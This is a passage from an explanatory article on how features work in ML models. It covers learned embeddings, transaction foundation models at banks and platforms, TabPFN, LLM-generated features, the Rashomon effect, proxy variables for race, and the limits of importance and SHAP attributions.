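The scores stay the same for these two customers and for anyone else, because (Q*w*) · (Q*z*) = *w* · *z* for any embedding *z*, weights *w* and rotation *Q*. But the second entry contributes 4 of Ana's 10 points in the original version and nothing in the rotated one. No fact about Ana makes either version the correct one, so the second entry has no definite meaning. Adding an L2 penalty doesn't change this, since the penalty is the same for both versions.

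The same algebra works for columns of age and income, but people fixed the meaning of those columns before training. The entries of an embedding have only the role that training gives them.

Ostroukhov and colleagues sometimes fit a plain logistic regression to the finished embedding from Revolut's model. This regression is the same kind of model as a scorecard. In the smallest version, the embedding has 192 entries, and anyone with access could print the weight on each one. But a loan officer would learn nothing from the weights, because no entry corresponds to a recorded fact.

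The argument applies wherever the next layer begins with weighted sums. But some steps inside a network process each number separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero, and rotating the numbers just before such a step would change the predictions. Individual numbers at those points may happen to correspond to something recognisable, but training does not require it.

Directions and distances can carry meaning even where single entries do not. For example, customers with irregular wages might all lie further than other customers along one direction in the space of 1,024 numbers. An analyst who knows which customers have irregular wages could find that direction, and would find it again after a rotation. But the analyst must first suspect that irregular wages matter, as would someone designing a column for them.

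### What companies report

Meta's older recommendation models used thousands of features, most of them hand-made, such as how often a user had clicked on posts about a given topic. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a replacement that drops the hand-made counts and ratios. It merges a user's actions into one sequence and adds slowly changing facts, such as which creators the user follows, at the points where they change. A large enough model can in principle compute the click rates from this sequence.

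In Meta's own A/B tests, which give the old and new systems to different users, the new ranking model raised the main engagement measure by 12.4 per cent and the main consumption measure by 4.4 per cent. It also did 285 times as much arithmetic as the old model, so dropping columns does not explain the whole gain. Zhai and colleagues found that the older design could still do better when computing power was limited, because of its hand-made features.

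X released the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets* (2026). In the description accompanying the May update, X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". Its older code included a reputation score for each user, calculated from the network of accounts.

This is plausible for the transformer that ranks posts, which uses a person's history of likes, replies and shares, but misleading as a description of the whole feed. The transformer predicts the probability of 15 listed actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter that examined the May code, counted 22 weighted actions and said engineers tuned the weights. X also lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly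 and filters out old posts. The update also supplies engagement counts and mutual-follow scores, which are hand-made, although they may be for other parts of the system. X reports no measured gain in its description.

In 2025, Stripe announced a payments model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The company said the model had increased its detection rate for "card testing" attacks on large businesses by 64 per cent. In these attacks, criminals try stolen card numbers to see which ones work. Stripe measured the gain itself, and its announcement did not include the earlier detection rate or the number of legitimate payments the model blocked.

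Nubank reported a smaller gain, but in more detail. Braithwaite and colleagues compared their model with the bank's existing boosted trees, which used 291 columns, and reported a relative improvement in AUC of 1.25 per cent. That would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The gain persisted over the six months after the training period, and the bank now uses the model to inform credit decisions for more than 100 million customers.

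However, the deployed model still uses hand-made columns. In a smaller experiment, the columns alone gave an AUC 0.96 per cent below that of the combined model, while the payment sequence alone was 2.83 per cent below. The columns therefore predicted better than the learned features, partly because they included information that the payments lacked, such as credit bureau scores. Braithwaite and colleagues could remove, without losing accuracy, 90 per cent of the transaction columns that the new model had made redundant.

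Revolut reports a 12.4 per cent relative gain in AUC for credit scoring, ten times Nubank's. Revolut's model uses events other than payments, which may explain part of the difference, but the model it replaced may also have been weaker than Nubank's old one. Outsiders cannot check, because Revolut treats the absolute figures as commercially sensitive. Predictions of whether a customer would be profitable improved by only 2.6 per cent. When Ostroukhov and colleagues added the customer's plan, region, balance and similar account facts to a small version of the model that had used only events, the share of fraud it caught rose by 86 per cent.

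Some published models were not yet fully deployed when their developers reported on them. *TREASURE* (2025), for example, presents Visa's tests on past card transactions.

### Models trained on invented tables

Many hospitals and small lenders have a table with a few thousand rows and no long event histories. *Tabular foundation models* learn how to predict from tables in general before they receive any of the user's data. The best known is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025).

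It is pre-trained on artificial tables. A program generates a set of variables, links them by random rules, adds noise and writes out a table. It then hides the target in some rows, and the network predicts the missing values from the rest of the table. After training on millions of such tables, the network's weights stay fixed. A lender enters its past borrowers' data, their outcomes and Ana's row together, and the network produces her probability of default without further training.

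Prior Labs says that version 2.5 of its TabPFN model uses alternating attention. The network represents the cells of the table as lists of numbers. One step mixes information between the cells of a row, so that Ana's income can affect how the network treats her missed payments. The next step mixes information down each column, so that the network can compare her income with other borrowers'. TabPFN doesn't use the column headings, so renaming "income" as "x7" makes no difference. Even if a builder names the columns carefully, the model computes its prediction through thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers.

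In 2022, boosted trees were still ahead of neural networks on medium-sized tables. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets, the model with default settings beat individually tuned tree models on tables of up to 10,000 rows. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the benchmark's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that combines and tunes many models. TabPFN-3.5 was ahead of AutoGluon, one of these automated systems, by 130 points on Elo, a rating system from chess. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 68 per cent of comparisons.

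The size limits have also grown. The version in *Nature* handled up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Macinchem's *tabpfn 3 technical report* (2026), a blog summary, repeats the developer's claim that TabPFN-3 beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables with up to a million rows and 200 features.

Most of these results come from the developer, but the benchmark is public, so others can repeat the tests. The average also hides large differences between datasets. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that on a breast cancer dataset, a basic version of TabPFN had an AUC of 0.885 and the boosted-tree program CatBoost had 0.830. On a dataset about software vulnerabilities, TabPFN had 0.554 and CatBoost had 0.693.

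*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena's tasks as IID, meaning that the training and test rows come from the same unchanging population. Most lenders face a changing one, because they train on last year's applicants and predict for next year's. The benchmark supports choosing a foundation model over trees for many small and medium tables, but it cannot show which will stay more accurate as customers change.

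### Language models that propose columns

A language model can also help create features that have names. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023) introduced a method called CAAFE in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*. The builder describes the dataset and its columns to the language model, which writes code for a new column and a short explanation of why it might help. CAAFE runs the code, trains a predictive model with and without the column, and keeps the column only if predictions on held-out rows improve. It then prompts the language model for another column.

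For a loan table, a language model might suggest a column for debt divided by income, as many bankers would. It writes code to compute the column and an explanation of why the column should help. A person can read the code and reject a column that makes no sense. However, the explanation is only a guess made before the column is tested. A better score shows that the column helped, but doesn't confirm the stated reason.

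In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (2024), Küken, Purucker and Hutter examined which operations language models choose when building features. The models favoured simple operations, such as adding two columns, and made too little use of more complex ones, such as grouping rows and averaging within each group. Calculating income relative to the district average requires this kind of grouping, and tabular models often cannot work out that feature for themselves. The language models in the study date from 2024, so newer ones may choose better.

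An automated agent can propose and test columns hundreds of times. As in any large search, some useless ones will pass by chance, but here each comes with a sensible explanation. The builder therefore needs to test the final columns on rows the agent has never used. Public benchmarks pose another problem, because a language model may have seen the dataset, or other people's solutions for it, during training.

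### What people still choose

Tadas Kriščiūnas, who leads credit data science at Revolut, says in NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* that feature engineering went from weeks or even months to "no time required for it at all". But Ostroukhov and colleagues' account of the model describes many choices that resemble feature engineering. They picked event sources for their expected usefulness, selected by hand which text fields to treat as categories, and divided amounts into ranges. They used 25 months of data and kept only the latest 6,500 events for very active users. Because this cut could remove early milestones, they separately added the dates of events such as a customer's first deposit. These dates are hand-made features, since someone had to judge which ones might be informative.

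A sequence model cannot use events that nobody logs, just as a scorecard cannot use facts that have no column. Ana's gap in wages appears in her account, but the letter explaining it does not, and someone paid in cash would have no salary entries. People also choose the target. Nubank predicts serious lateness after six months and Revolut predicts default within twelve, while X's weights determine how much a reply counts relative to a like.

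Whether builders lose understanding when they give up named columns depends on what they had learned from the names. A name shows what goes into a model. Ana can check the entry "missed payments: 2" against her own records, and a lawyer can object to a column for nationality. Somebody reading the columns might notice that the debt-collection department calls only after a default. Nubank found a similar leak in its raw payments, where early repayments of instalment purchases had changed the recorded times of transactions and so revealed later events. A list of columns would not have shown this leak, which automated checks found by comparing current records with older copies.

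But builders can learn little from a column's name about what the column does in the model, or even what it records, as Rotterdam's comment and language columns showed. Income is clearly named in a boosted-tree model too, but no single weight gives its effect on Ana's score. In such a model, the names helped builders understand the inputs but also made it easy to overestimate how well they understood the calculation.

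Sequence models keep part of that knowledge of the inputs, since each payment still has a date, an amount and a description that a customer can dispute. But they no longer have named summaries between the payments and the prediction. Ana could still correct a wrong payment, but she could not tell from the embedding whether the model had treated her two months without wages as bad luck or as a sign of risk.

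## Why a model's weights do not show which features matter

Very different sets of weights can give the same predictions, and training produces only one of them. The weights in the finished model may therefore depend on the regularization penalty, the training sample or even the order of the columns. This applies even to a scorecard, which looks easier to read than a sequence model because each column has a name and a single weight.

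### Two copies of one column

Suppose a lender buys reports from two credit bureaus, A and B, which list the same number of missed payments for every borrower. The best rule adds 1 to the score for each missed payment. Ana has missed two, so she should get 2 points, and any pair of weights on the two bureaus' counts that adds up to 1 gives her 2 points.

| Weights on A and B | Ana's points | Sum of sizes (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
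|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, −2 | 6 − 4 | 5 | 13 |

Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same predictions for every borrower, so more data would not help to choose between pairs.

An L2 penalty picks equal weights. If one weight is 0.5 + *t*, the other must be 0.5 − *t*, and their squares add up to 0.5 + 2*t*², which is smallest when *t* is zero. An L1 penalty rules out 3 and −2, but it leaves a tie between all the pairs with no negative weight, because their sizes always add up to 1. The result then depends on the software. One common method starts with both weights at zero and adjusts one column at a time, so the column it reaches first gets all the weight. Swapping the two columns in the file would swap the weights. (Both penalties also shrink the total a little below 1, but the split works the same way.)

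Someone who sees weights of 1 and 0 might cancel the contract with bureau B because its reports look worthless. Someone who sees 3 and −2 might think that missed payments at bureau B make a borrower safer. Decision trees have a similar problem, because both copies offer equally good splits and the program must choose between them by an arbitrary rule. If it chooses at random in each tree, the copies share the splits and each looks about half as important as a single column would.

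### Why signs flip

Real columns are rarely identical, but they are often nearly so. Suppose the bureaus agree about 990 of 1,000 borrowers, and bureau B lists one extra missed payment for the other ten. The lender fits a linear model of the probability of default, without a penalty. The two columns' contribution can be written as

(weight on A + weight on B) × A + weight on B × (B − A)

For the 990, B − A is zero, so their outcomes determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose this sum is 0.10, or 10 percentage points of risk per missed payment. The weight on B then depends entirely on the other ten people. If we would expect two of the ten to default based on bureau A's figures, the weights come out as follows.

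| Defaults among the ten | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

If four of the ten default, their default rate is 20 percentage points higher than expected. Training assigns the excess to bureau B and has to make the weight on A negative to keep the sum of the weights at 0.10. None of these results would be unusual, because if each of the ten has a 20 per cent risk, between one and four will default about 86 per cent of the time. A lender that retrains its model every year could see both signs reverse because three more people repaid their loans, while its predictions for the other 990 hardly changed.

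An L2 penalty makes such reversals less likely by keeping the two weights close together. An L1 penalty tends to give all the weight to the column that fits slightly better, which may be a different column in the next sample.

A weight's sign can also change without chance variation, because each weight depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of low-income and high-income borrowers. 80 per cent of the low-income borrowers take small loans, and 80 per cent of the high-income borrowers take large ones.

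| Default rate (per cent) | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 25 |
| High income | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone | 17 | 13 |

If a lender's model has loan size as its only feature, a large loan lowers the predicted risk by 4 points, because most people with large loans earn more. If the lender adds income, a large loan raises the predicted risk by 5 points. Both weights are correct, but the first compares all borrowers with large loans to all those with small ones, while the second compares borrowers who have the same income but different loan sizes. The effect of loan size therefore cannot be stated without saying which other features the model has.

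### When one feature works in both directions

In a linear model, a higher income moves everyone's score in the same direction, but in a tree model the direction can depend on other features. Suppose a tree first tests whether an applicant has supplied payslips and then whether the stated income is above 2,500 euros. For people with payslips, the higher income subtracts 0.6 from the score. For people without them, it adds 0.4, perhaps because some of them exaggerated. If 40 per cent of applicants have payslips, the average effect is 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, although income affects everybody's score.

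Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The card and phone columns in the fraud example also interacted. A model with hundreds of trees can contain thousands of interactions, many involving three or more features.

Programs for boosted trees usually report how much the splits on each column reduced the error. This figure would show that the model uses income, but not whether income raised or lowered a particular applicant's prediction. A bank that relied on it to tell applicants "your income counted against you" would be guessing, and would be wrong for some of them.

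### Many good models

Duplicate columns are an extreme case of a more general problem, which is that many different models in the same family can have almost the same error. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. With 30 features, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually have errors within 1 per cent of the best.

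He illustrated this with three equations, each using five features. Only one feature appeared in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in another. In his own experiments, removing 2 or 3 per cent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with nearly the same error on test data. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions that predicted about equally well.

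In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) used records of Boston mortgage applications to simulate which borrowers would default. They drew ten samples from this simulated population and trained a lasso on each, with more than 80 columns to choose from. The lasso selected a few columns consistently, but it selected most in some samples and not others, with no clear pattern. The overall distribution of predicted risks was similar across samples. An investigator who judged the lender by the columns in its model could therefore have reached ten different conclusions about essentially the same pricing policy.

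Breiman thought a more accurate model could give better information about which features matter. He tested this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients, which listed 19 features and whether each patient survived. Diaconis and Efron had earlier drawn 500 random samples from the same patients and selected features in each. None of the four features originally chosen as important was selected in more than 60 per cent of the samples, so they concluded that the original selection should not be taken too seriously.

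Breiman first fitted a logistic regression, in which features 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty. Using only those two gave an error rate of 22.9 per cent, worse than the 20.6 per cent from predicting that everyone would survive. He then used a *random forest*, which trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. To measure importance, he shuffled one column at a time and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for features 12 and 17. Either one alone gave an error of 14.3 per cent, and using both was no better, because they were highly correlated and could replace each other. This explained the earlier result, because when one was selected in a sample, the other usually looked unnecessary, so neither could appear very often.

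The hepatitis example supports Breiman's advice to check a model's accuracy before interpreting it. But accuracy alone doesn't show which features matter, because an accurate model could have used feature 12, feature 17 or a mixture. The forest helped because Breiman then tested the two features separately. Rudin (2025) argues more broadly in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models fit equally well, statisticians cannot tell from the fit which one generated the data.

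### A range instead of a number

One response is to study all the good models together. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a *Rashomon set* as every model of a chosen kind whose average error is no more than a small amount ε above that of a reference model. For each model in the set, they measure its reliance on a feature:

reliance = error after scrambling the feature / error before

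Scrambling a feature gives each person somebody else's value for it. A reliance of 1 means the model does just as well with the scrambled values, and a reliance of 2 means its error doubles. Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance on the feature across the whole set of models.

The two identical columns show why this is useful. Suppose the target equals the column plus random noise that varies as much as the column does, and the error is the average squared mistake. For a model whose weight on bureau A is *w*, scrambling that column multiplies the error by 1 + 2*w*². With A's weight listed first, the reliance on A is 1 for weights of 0 and 1, 1.5 for equal weights, 3 for weights of 1 and 0, and 19 for weights of 3 and −2. A report on a single model would give just one such figure as the importance of bureau A. The range starts at 1 because a good model can do without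 bureau A's column. It has no upper end unless the lender limits the size of the weights.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending. They could not inspect its calculation, so they built models that imitated its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County. They allowed errors up to about 10 per cent above the reference model's.

| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over all good models |
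|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, previous offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

The reference model hardly used race and sex, but another model that imitated COMPAS about as well could rely on them so much that scrambling them raised its error by 56 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, which is stronger evidence than one model could provide that age and criminal history matter more to the score. The conclusion still requires assuming that at least one model in the set relies on these features, or on unrecorded proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. The figure of 3.61 also came from the limit Fisher and colleagues placed on their models, so the true reliance could be higher.

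The ratio can detect interactions that cancel out on average. Fisher and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about cause and effect, that an ideal model's reliance on a yes-or-no feature, such as a medical treatment, increases with both the average effect and how much the effect varies between people. A treatment that helps half the patients and harms the other half would therefore count as important. But the ratio, like the tree programs' figure, does not show who benefits.

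They also describe a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among people with the same values for the other features. It measures information that the other columns do not contain. It is 1 for each of the two identical bureau columns, which might mislead a lender into dropping both when it needs to keep one.

Later methods report more than the two ends of the range. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes methods that plot a feature's importance in each good model, estimate how often each importance value occurs, or look for features that are consistently more important than others. It also considers the effect of unrecorded features, which are a serious problem because a Rashomon set contains only models of the available columns. If job loss causes defaults but has no column, it will have zero importance in every model in the set.

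*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) tests how misleading a single model can be. It ranks features by how much the results worsen without each one, first using only the best small decision tree and then using at least 10,000 trees that are nearly as good. It compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. On a diabetes dataset, tau was 0.71, so the single tree's ranking was reasonably close to the ranking from many trees. On the "bank" dataset, tau was −0.22, and the top five features were also quite different. On the "anneal" dataset, tau was 0.02, but the top five features were mostly the same, so much of the disagreement was about features that mattered little.

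Using the best 100 trees raised the three values to 0.89, 0.64 and 0.59, so a builder may not need every good model to get a much more stable ranking. But these trees had at most four levels of questions, and nobody can list all the good models in a large family of neural networks in the same way.

### Gene lists that predict cancer

Medical researchers faced this problem when they tried to predict breast-cancer outcomes from the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour. Each group published a "signature", a list of genes whose activity was associated with survival, but the lists had almost no genes in common. One possible explanation was that the groups had studied different patients and used different equipment and statistical methods.

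Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed most of these differences by using one dataset and one method. They changed only which patients they used to select the genes, and still got many different lists that predicted outcomes about equally well. Kela, Ein-Dor, Getz and colleagues (2005), in a short summary of the work, give three reasons: many genes are correlated with survival, the correlations are similar in strength, and they vary a lot between groups of patients.

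With 100 patients, a measured correlation typically differs from the true one by about 0.1. If several hundred genes have true correlations between 0.25 and 0.35, chance largely determines which of them rank in the top 70. A gene can rank 70th in one sample and 400th in the next, with no change in its biology.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested gene lists that should have been unrelated to cancer. One came from a study of laughter after meals, another from mice that had lost fights, and a third from skin cells in different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 Dutch patients. They then compared 47 published cancer signatures with random gene lists of the same length. Twenty-eight were not significantly better than the random lists, and 11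 did worse than the median random list. Over 90 per cent of the random lists with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

Most of the effect came from how fast the tumour's cells were dividing. Fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and 58 per cent of the measured genes were correlated with an index of cell division. A random list of 100 genes will therefore usually contain dozens of weak, noisy measures of growth, and combining them cancels some of the noise. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for the index, the signatures lost most of their association with survival. So although the signatures did predict survival, a gene's inclusion in one was poor evidence that it had any special role in cancer.

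*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures were only weakly predictive, with death rates in the high-risk group about twice those in the low-risk group, and that Venet and colleagues tested them on a single group of patients. It argues that a signature with a real biological basis should also work on other groups. This is a fair criticism of the laughter example, but it weakens the main result less, because Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison of published and random signatures on a second group. At most 31 per cent of the published signatures did better in that group than the best 5 per cent of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later generated 48,000 random signatures and got similar results, but it used the original Dutch patients, so it is not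 an independent confirmation.

### Why deleting a column does not delete its information

Some researchers had tried to rule out the effect of cell division by removing the genes known to be involved in it. Venet and colleagues tested this approach on a signature of embryonic stem cells. Removing those genes eliminated the strongest correlations with the index, but the remaining genes were still much more correlated with it than genes in general, because many other genes carry some of the same information.

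The same thing can happen when a lender deletes a protected characteristic such as race. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a table has 25 yes-or-no columns that each match a person's group 60 per cent of the time. If the columns are independent within each group, a majority vote of the columns identifies the group correctly 85 per cent of the time. With 101 such columns, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. Real columns overlap, so each adds less than this. A model can use the combined information by giving each column a little weight, without explicitly reconstructing the group.

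Gillis and Spiess tested the effect of removing race from their simulated mortgage data. They trained random forests on 2,000 borrowers and compared the predicted risks of White, Black and Hispanic applicants in a new sample. Race had no direct effect on default in the simulation, but the groups differed in other characteristics that did. Removing race barely changed the gaps in predicted risk. Also removing the ten columns most strongly correlated with race narrowed the gaps but did not eliminate them. Rotterdam's twenty or so language columns had similarly acted as proxies for migrant background.

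The defaults were simulated, so the experiment shows how deletion can fail but not how large the remaining gap would be at a real bank. Gillis and Spiess cite work by Fuster and colleagues on actual mortgage performance that also found a limited effect from excluding race. A remaining gap does not prove that the model uses the other columns as a substitute for race, because some of them, such as income, could predict default equally well within each group.

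Deleting race from a model's inputs can even make the model less fair. Suppose a credit score leaves out loans from small finance companies, which minority borrowers use more often. The score will then predict repayment less reliably for those borrowers. A model that is given each borrower's race could learn to put less weight on the score for that group, whereas a model without race has to use the same weight for everyone.

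The size of the gap also depends on who applies. Gillis and Spiess applied the same trained model to applicants from Suffolk County, which includes urban parts of the Boston area, and to applicants from more rural areas. The predicted risks of the racial groups were similar in the rural areas but quite different in Suffolk County. Because the model was the same, nobody could have learned the size of either gap by inspecting the model alone. Gillis and Spiess therefore propose that regulators run lenders' models on a chosen population and examine the resulting prices.

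### Are stable predictions enough?

It may not matter which features a model relies on if its predictions are stable and nobody needs reasons for them. For example, a company that wants to know how many people will click on an advert can use any of a hundred equally accurate models.

Predictions can be much more stable than the features behind them. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) combined eight breast-cancer datasets into one of 1,372 samples and developed gene signatures from separate parts of it. With 600 samples each, two signatures shared only 16.6 per cent of their genes on average. Yet even with 300 samples, the outcomes they predicted agreed in up to 94.6 per cent of cases.

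This supports the reply for many purposes, but at least 5 per cent of patients would get a different prediction from a different, equally defensible list. That hardly affects an estimate of how many patients in a region will relapse, but it matters a good deal to a patient whose treatment depends on the prediction. Gillis and Spiess also note that their lending models produced similar totals but disagreed about some individuals. Averaging the predictions of many models can reduce this disagreement, and Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which it also improved accuracy. However, an average of hundreds of models has no short list of features to inspect.

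The people most affected are often those with unusual records. Suppose bureau B deletes Ana's two missed payments after reading the letter about her employer, but bureau A keeps them. With weights of 0.20 on A and −0.10 on B, the two columns add 40 percentage points to her predicted risk. With those weights swapped, they subtract 20 points. Both models came from ordinary samples, and each of the 990 borrowers with matching reports is treated the same by both.

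Models whose predictions agreed in the past can also disagree once the data changes. If bureau B starts to count late phone bills and adds one missed payment to most people's records, one of these models will lower those people's predicted risk by 10 points and the other will raise it by 20. A test on last year's data would have shown almost no difference between the two, so a lender that looked only at the predictions would have had no warning. By comparing the weights across samples, the lender could have learned that its model depended on how closely the bureaus agreed.

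## What feature-attribution tools measure, and how encoding changes their answer

A builder who cannot rely on a model's weights can use a *feature attribution* tool, which gives each feature a number for its contribution. Some tools rate features across the whole model, while others explain a single prediction, such as Ana's refusal. Most compare what the model does with and without a feature. But a trained model needs a value in every column, so the tool has to substitute another value for the feature's own, and the results depend heavily on which value it uses.

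### Adding up the splits

The measure that takes the least computation is a by-product of training decision trees. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, splitting them by whether they had missed more than one payment reduced the squared error from 16 to 12.1. *Split importance* assigns that reduction of 3.9 to missed payments. If a later split on income reduces the error by another 1.5, income gets 1.5. The program adds up each feature's reductions over every split in every tree. Many programs replace squared error with the Gini index, which measures how mixed the outcomes in a group are, and call the result Gini importance. For yes-or-no outcomes, it ranks the features of a given tree in the same order as squared error does.

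Split importance takes almost no extra computing, because training has already calculated every reduction. Its main fault is that it favours columns that offer more possible splits, because a tree looks for the best available split and more options give a column more chances of a lucky match. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data*, a study that applied random forests to records of how students solved test problems, gives this as the reason the measure favours features with many categories. A program that considers every way of dividing the categories into two groups has the following number of splits to try.

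| Categories in the column | Possible splits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 511 |
| 20 | 524,287 |

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect by generating 120 cases with a random yes-or-no outcome and five random features unrelated to it. One feature was numerical, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. An unbiased measure would have given all five the same average importance over 1,000 repetitions. Gini importance was strongly biased towards the numerical feature and those with many categories. Counts of how often the trees used each feature were also biased, but less so.

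A lender could therefore find "employer" near the top of its list mainly because the column has 10,000 different values. Encoding also affects the ranking. If the lender gives 300 districts integer codes, a single column has 299 possible cuts and receives all the importance assigned to district. One-hot encoding divides that importance among 300 columns with one possible cut each, so perhaps none of them makes the top ten.

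Strobl and colleagues recommend trees that choose a feature with a statistical test before looking for the best cut. They also found that the usual practice of letting a case appear more than once in a tree's training sample adds to the bias, so they draw each case at most once. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, developed a corrected measure that removes the bias and is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary one.

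### Shuffling a column

Breiman's test on the hepatitis patients, in which he shuffled one column at a time, is known as *permutation importance*. Suppose a lender's model is right about 85 of 100 borrowers held out of training. The lender shuffles the missed-payments column, so each borrower gets somebody else's number, and runs the model again without retraining it. If the model is now right about 76, the importance of missed payments is 9 percentage points. Averaging over several shuffles makes the figure less dependent on one random order.

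In the simulation by Strobl and colleagues, the permutation importance of the useless features averaged about zero, as it should. But it varied more between simulated datasets for features with more categories. A builder has only one dataset, in which a useless column with 20 categories might score well above zero and misleadingly appear to matter.

Shuffling also creates rows that describe impossible people. If a lender shuffles the years that applicants have spent in their current job, a 22-year-old may be listed with 30 years. The model wasn't trained on rows like this, so its predictions for them may not be sensible, but those predictions still count towards the result.

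The effect can be large for the two credit bureaus that report the same number of missed payments. If a model puts weights of 3 on bureau A and −2 on bureau B, Ana's two missed payments give her 6 − 4 = 2 points. If shuffling replaces her entry at bureau A with a 0, she gets −4 points, which is lower than any real borrower's score. If it replaces the entry with a 5, she gets 11. These extreme scores make bureau A look very important, even though a good model wouldn't need it.

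In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues found that ordinary shuffling favours features correlated with others. Shuffling breaks a column's connection with the other columns as well as with the outcome, and either break can increase the error. Their alternative, like the conditional version of reliance that Fisher and colleagues describe, shuffles a column only among rows with similar values in related columns. Years in the job would then move only between applicants of about the same age, which avoids most impossible combinations of the two. But this method gives almost no importance to a column that has a near-copy elsewhere in the table.

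### Dividing up a single prediction

Neither measure explains why the model gave Ana a high score. SHAP, the most widely used method for explaining single predictions, takes the difference between her score and the average score and divides it among her features. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort.

1. Start with the average prediction, as if nothing were known about the person.
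2. Reveal the person's features one at a time, and credit each feature with the change in the expected prediction when it is revealed.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the features, because a feature's credit can depend on which ones came before it.
4. Average each feature's credits over all the orders.

As a formula, the credit of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

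where *n* is the number of features and the sum covers every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. The *value function* v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each of the two orders counts for one half.

The card-fraud example has only two features. The fraud rate was 9 per cent when the card and the phone were in different places, 1 per cent when they were together, and 5 per cent on average. Suppose a model predicts these rates, and a payment comes from abroad while the customer's phone is at home. Learning the location of either the card or the phone alone leaves the expected prediction at 5 per cent, but learning both raises it to 9. The feature learned second therefore gets 4 points of credit and the first gets none, so each gets 2 when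 averaged over both orders. The credits add up to 4, the difference between the prediction and the average, as SHAP credits always do.

With n features, the exact calculation compares 2^(n−1) pairs of sets for each feature, which is more than 500 million pairs when n is 30. Some models, such as trees, have fast exact methods, but general-purpose SHAP programs sample the sets. They also need a *background*, a collection of other people's rows that supplies values for the features not yet known.

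A feature's attribution depends on which background applicants the tool uses for comparison. Suppose a linear model adds 0.6 to the score for each missed payment, and Ana has two. Compared with all applicants, who average 0.5 missed payments, her attribution for this feature is 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9. Compared with other refused applicants, who average two, it is zero. Both figures are correct. The first helps to explain why Ana scored higher than a typical applicant, and the second shows that missed payments don't explain any difference between her score and the average for other refused applicants.

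### What a copied column gets

Suppose a model's prediction is the value of x₁, and its table also has a column x₂ that is an exact copy of x₁. Both are −1 for half the people and 1 for the other half, so the average prediction is 0. For a person with a 1 in both columns, the prediction is 1, and SHAP has to divide that 1 between the two features.

The result depends on how the program fills in an unknown feature. Under the *marginal* convention, it draws the value from everybody, regardless of what is known about the person. Under the *conditional* convention, it draws only from people who share that person's known features.

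| Known features | Expected prediction, marginal | Expected prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

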